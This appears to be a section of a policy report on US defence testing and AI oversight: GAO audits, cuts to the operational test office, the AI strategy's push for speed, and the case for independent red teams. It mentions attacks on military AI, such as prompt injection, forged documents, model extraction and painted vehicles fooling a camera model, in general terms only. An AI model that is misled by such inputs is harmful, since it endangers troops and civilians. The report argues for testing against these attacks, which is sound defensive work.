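The December 2025 audit compared the department's testing policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, giving testers the contractor's digital models and asking users for feedback throughout. The auditors also visited three test organisations and read the documents of eight programmes. They found the practices mainly in the policies for software and urgent purchases, and largely missing from the policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending.

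GAO examined policies rather than guidance because guidance is generally optional. Much of the department's advice on adversarial testing during development is in guidebooks, which a programme can ignore without breaking a rule.

Some of the interviews in this audit bear on red teaming, although the audit did not cover it. Air Force testers said they had sometimes needed an extra year of negotiations to get data and models from a contractor, which is longer than the whole nine-month scout programme. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said testers had traditionally not shared their findings until somebody signed the final report. If a red team had to wait two months to report a blind spot, the scout's developers would lose a full round of training.

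Cyber security is an exception because the department's policy already requires every programme, whichever route it follows, to repeat cyber tests throughout a system's life. This is another reason to include AI attacks in the cyber plan.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which called for formal agreements with users about feedback on Navy systems. The department accepted that testers should help with acquisition strategies, but said its test policies could not require this, so other officials would have to change the acquisition policy first. The Navy also wanted to wait for that change, so even recommendations accepted in principle may take years to affect a programme.

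GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the department's most expensive programmes, including the Navy's Orca uncrewed submarine and MQ-25 refuelling drone. It deals mainly with cost, delays and immature technology. It also tracks whether programmes complete key cyber security assessments before the events they should inform, which is closer to red teaming than anything in the December audit. But a programme could complete every cyber assessment without testing its camera model on a painted truck. Choosing programmes by cost also tends to leave out cheap drones and software.

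### Fast-track programmes and a smaller test office

The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast track for programmes that aim to finish within five years, and it lets them skip some of the usual steps. GAO's June 2026 audit, *Weapon Systems Testing*, examined how staff cuts had affected the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, including its oversight of these programmes. The office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes as of February 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

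The other 95 or so may still be tested by their own service, but the Pentagon's independent testing office does not check whether those tests are good enough. Staff at the office told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the fast track to avoid some operational and live fire tests, but GAO did not report that any service had done so.

According to the July assessment, 18 of 40 programmes that entered the fast track between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. A red team on such a programme would have less time than usual to attack a less finished system.

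The cuts began in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to reduce its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of the 126 posts, 106 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The plan also left the office 15 military staff and one senior leader, as Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* reported. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

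The office has since recovered some posts, but unevenly. GAO lists the authorised civilian positions by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

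The May figures add up to only 89 of the 126 posts. The rest were presumably in two directorates that the office abolished, one of which dealt with emerging technologies.

The scout would probably come under the land area, which has kept about a quarter of its posts, while the cyber programme has almost fully recovered. An attack on the scout's update server might therefore get more expert attention than an attack with paint. The remaining staff also reported a gap in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Ending a support contract cut off their access to test data for about two months.

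The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. This drop overstates the loss of oversight, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

Defense News points out that the audit found a risk of undetected faults reaching troops but no confirmed case. However, the audit ended only about a year after the cuts began, and a weapon whose test plan got less attention in 2025 might not reach troops for several years. Congress had ordered the office to report on how the cuts affected its testing, but by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline.

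### The staff who oversee AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making its AI safe and trustworthy. That approach includes testing and monitoring, but the audit was not an assessment of red teaming.

The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). An incomplete list makes it harder to share red teams between projects, because nobody can assign a team to a project they don't know about.

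In mid-2025, the auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use. Officials on the other four had not, but those projects aren't necessarily safer, because their teams may not have looked hard for risks. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects can't represent all 378, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

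Two survey answers describe obstacles familiar to red teams. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit, the Air Force said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. The Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where people would need them for the most sensitive projects.

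Coordination was also weak. The council that brings together the department's Responsible AI staff did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting how often it should meet. Officials in four parts of the department told the auditors that collaboration could have helped solve problems they faced during the gap. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan remained unfinished.

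*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that the division in charge of this work had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation that began in August 2025, when the department's AI office began reporting to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The Under Secretary also oversees developmental testing, so the move could bring AI specialists and testers closer together. It also makes one official responsible for both spreading AI quickly and checking it during development.

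The department agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staffing problem. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after GAO published the audit.

### A strategy built on speed

The department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI first" force, new development timelines, and AI models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. In the strategy, the department tells its staff to measure new AI by its effect on the mission. This approach is compatible with red teaming, provided that testers measure the effect while the system is under attack.

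The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by statute (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). The directive on autonomous weapons and the manual on AI-enabled systems are the department's own rules, so the board could presumably waive much of what they require.

The strategy also calls for the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. In a month, a red team could run its library of known attacks on a new language model and spend a week or two inventing others, but it would have little time to test the model inside each office's software, where a forged document might do the most harm. Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the old barriers but argue that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it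 adopts. They make a similar complaint about the White House memorandum of June 2026, which lists assurance among its aims but doesn't make any office responsible for it or fund it.

According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department also missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had said nothing publicly about their progress.

Hegseth's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command has an equally tight schedule. He announced it in September 2026 to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists the target dates:

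| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | The project's leaders send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | They consult Congress about the command's powers, including powers to buy equipment |
| 7 January 2027 | The Pentagon sends the president its choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | The command reaches its initial operating capability |

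None of these milestones concerns testing, but there is still time to add some that do. A single command could help by running one expert red team for many kinds of drone and sharing findings about one drone with every unit that uses a similar model. But if the command can buy drones as well as use them, its red team should report to somebody outside the command.

### What Congress has required

Congress has dealt with AI security mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The 2024 act ordered a bug bounty for large AI models that the department was adopting, and a study of vulnerabilities in military AI applications. The 2026 act gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to produce a policy on the cyber security of AI, covering threats such as altered models, prompt injection, model extraction and attacks through suppliers. It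 also called for a security framework for companies that supply AI to the department.

These threats apply more to the headquarters agent and the scout's update server than to a truck with striped paint. A security policy also leaves many decisions to the programmes, such as how many days of attack testing a system needs.

The 2026 act also requires the department to request enough money for the operational test office to carry out its legal duties. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programmes. Such a requirement would probably help red teams more than another AI policy, because someone outside the programme would have to examine the test plan.

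### Is slow testing more dangerous?

Hegseth argues that delay itself endangers troops. According to Defense News, he has said that the department means "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". On AI, NPR quotes him as saying that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". If an army takes years to perfect the scout, soldiers will walk up the forest road without it in the meantime, and some may die in ambushes that even a flawed scout would have prevented.

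Complaints about delay are justified, since GAO found that major weapon programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. An AI model designed 12 years ago would be obsolete now, however thoroughly it had been tested.

Testing often does not cause the delay, though. GAO calls it the "canary in the coal mine" because tests tend to reveal that a programme's original plans were too optimistic. Cutting the tests leaves those plans in place, and the troops find the faults instead. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to the test office "reckless and damaging". Civilians may also suffer from an untested weakness, for example if an enemy can make a weapon mistake a bus for a military truck.

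Kane and Chaudhry add that haste can defeat its own purpose. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, its users learn not to trust it and work around it. An army that fielded the scout in nine months but still had to watch all its video might gain little over one that waited.

The other argument for speed is that an army learns faster from real use than from tests. Suppose the militia changes its paint every ten weeks. After a failure, the army needs three weeks to find the cause and collect new pictures, and three more to train a new model, so the scouts are exposed for six weeks out of ten. If the red team spends another two weeks attacking the repaired model before the army issues it, the scouts are exposed for eight. They could be ambushed again during those extra two weeks.

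But if an untested repair works only on the original stripes, the scouts could be exposed for all ten weeks. The calculation also holds only if somebody notices the problem immediately. If it takes four weeks to connect the ambushes with the paint, the repair arrives just as the militia changes its pattern.

As in the nine-month plan, the army could reduce the cost of testing by limiting the first deployment while the red team attacks the same version.

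### What war teaches

Evidence from the war in Ukraine partly supports both sides. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, was 70% effective at hitting targets when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later it was 6% effective, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming.

GPS jamming was a well-known threat, and a red team could have tried several kinds on the Excalibur shell before it went to war. Supporters of speed can still fairly say that a two-year trial would not have predicted the jamming of the seventh week. The figures show that a good test result can go out of date within weeks. They don't show how quickly an enemy could defeat a learned camera model, because Excalibur doesn't have one.

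The zebra stripes on Russian trucks are closer to the scout's problem, and Ukrainian developers have a strong reason to retrain their models quickly. But there is no public count of how many striped trucks the drones missed before or after any fix, so the speed of this cycle is still a guess.

Quick repair also works better for a drone that returns to its unit each evening than for a missile in storage. The missile needs much more testing before delivery because the army has fewer chances to correct it.

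Advocates of learning in the field tend to overlook a further difficulty, which is that a country at peace has no enemy trying to defeat its equipment. Ukraine learns quickly partly because Russia attacks its equipment every day. If the US Army gave the scout to a unit in Kentucky, the soldiers would soon find out whether it got stuck in mud, but nobody would be painting trucks to deceive it. An army at peace can learn about reliability and convenience from fast fielding, but it needs a red team to learn about attacks.

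The US campaign against Iran in 2026 shows how widely a military can use AI in war. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a system called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many people may have checked the targets at the same time, but the pace left them less time to notice a forged report. The figures don't show how accurate the targeting was or whether Iran tried to deceive the model.

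### Who pays, who can delay and who sees the report

A skilled red team can still have little influence if it depends on the people whose work it attacks. One form of dependence is financial. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers have no funds of their own for new digital tools, so they rely on programmes to pay for them. The manager whose schedule would suffer from a bad result may therefore decide what the red team can afford. This can weaken a test even when the manager acts in good faith. If the scout's mast costs more than expected, for example, the manager can easily save money by cutting the last five days of red team work.

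A fixed budget from outside the programme would be safer. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center already pays for some new test equipment, but only if it meets the needs of more than one service. Tools for attacking models that process camera images should qualify, since the Army, Navy and Air Force all use such models. The red team's days on each programme would need separate funding.

The power to delay a programme matters just as much. A red team can normally only report its findings. The operational test office can refuse to approve a test plan for a programme on its oversight list, and three senior officials can refuse to approve an autonomous weapon unless it is exempt or has a waiver. For most of the roughly 110 fast-track programmes, the people who can stop work are mainly in the service that wants the weapon.

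Rank affects these arguments too. The test office's deputy directors used to have roughly the standing of a two-star general. The reorganisation abolished their posts and gave their duties to lower-ranking staff who also have other jobs. The director told the auditors that he was trying to turn these staff members' positions into senior supervisory posts. That should help, because it is hard for a junior official to persuade a general to accept a three-month delay over a paint pattern. Few AI programmes seem to have anyone like the senior outside official who backed the Navy's submarine red team.

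Test results are now harder for outsiders to access. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon's test office removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, has put copies of the annual reports and oversight lists online.

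A public report could state whether an independent red team tested the system, how many days and what access the team had, and whether anyone repeated the attacks after repairs, all without describing the attacks. Members of Congress could then ask about gaps in the testing without learning how to exploit them. A commander whose platoon relies on the system needs more detail, including the conditions in which it failed and any attacks the testers had no time to try.
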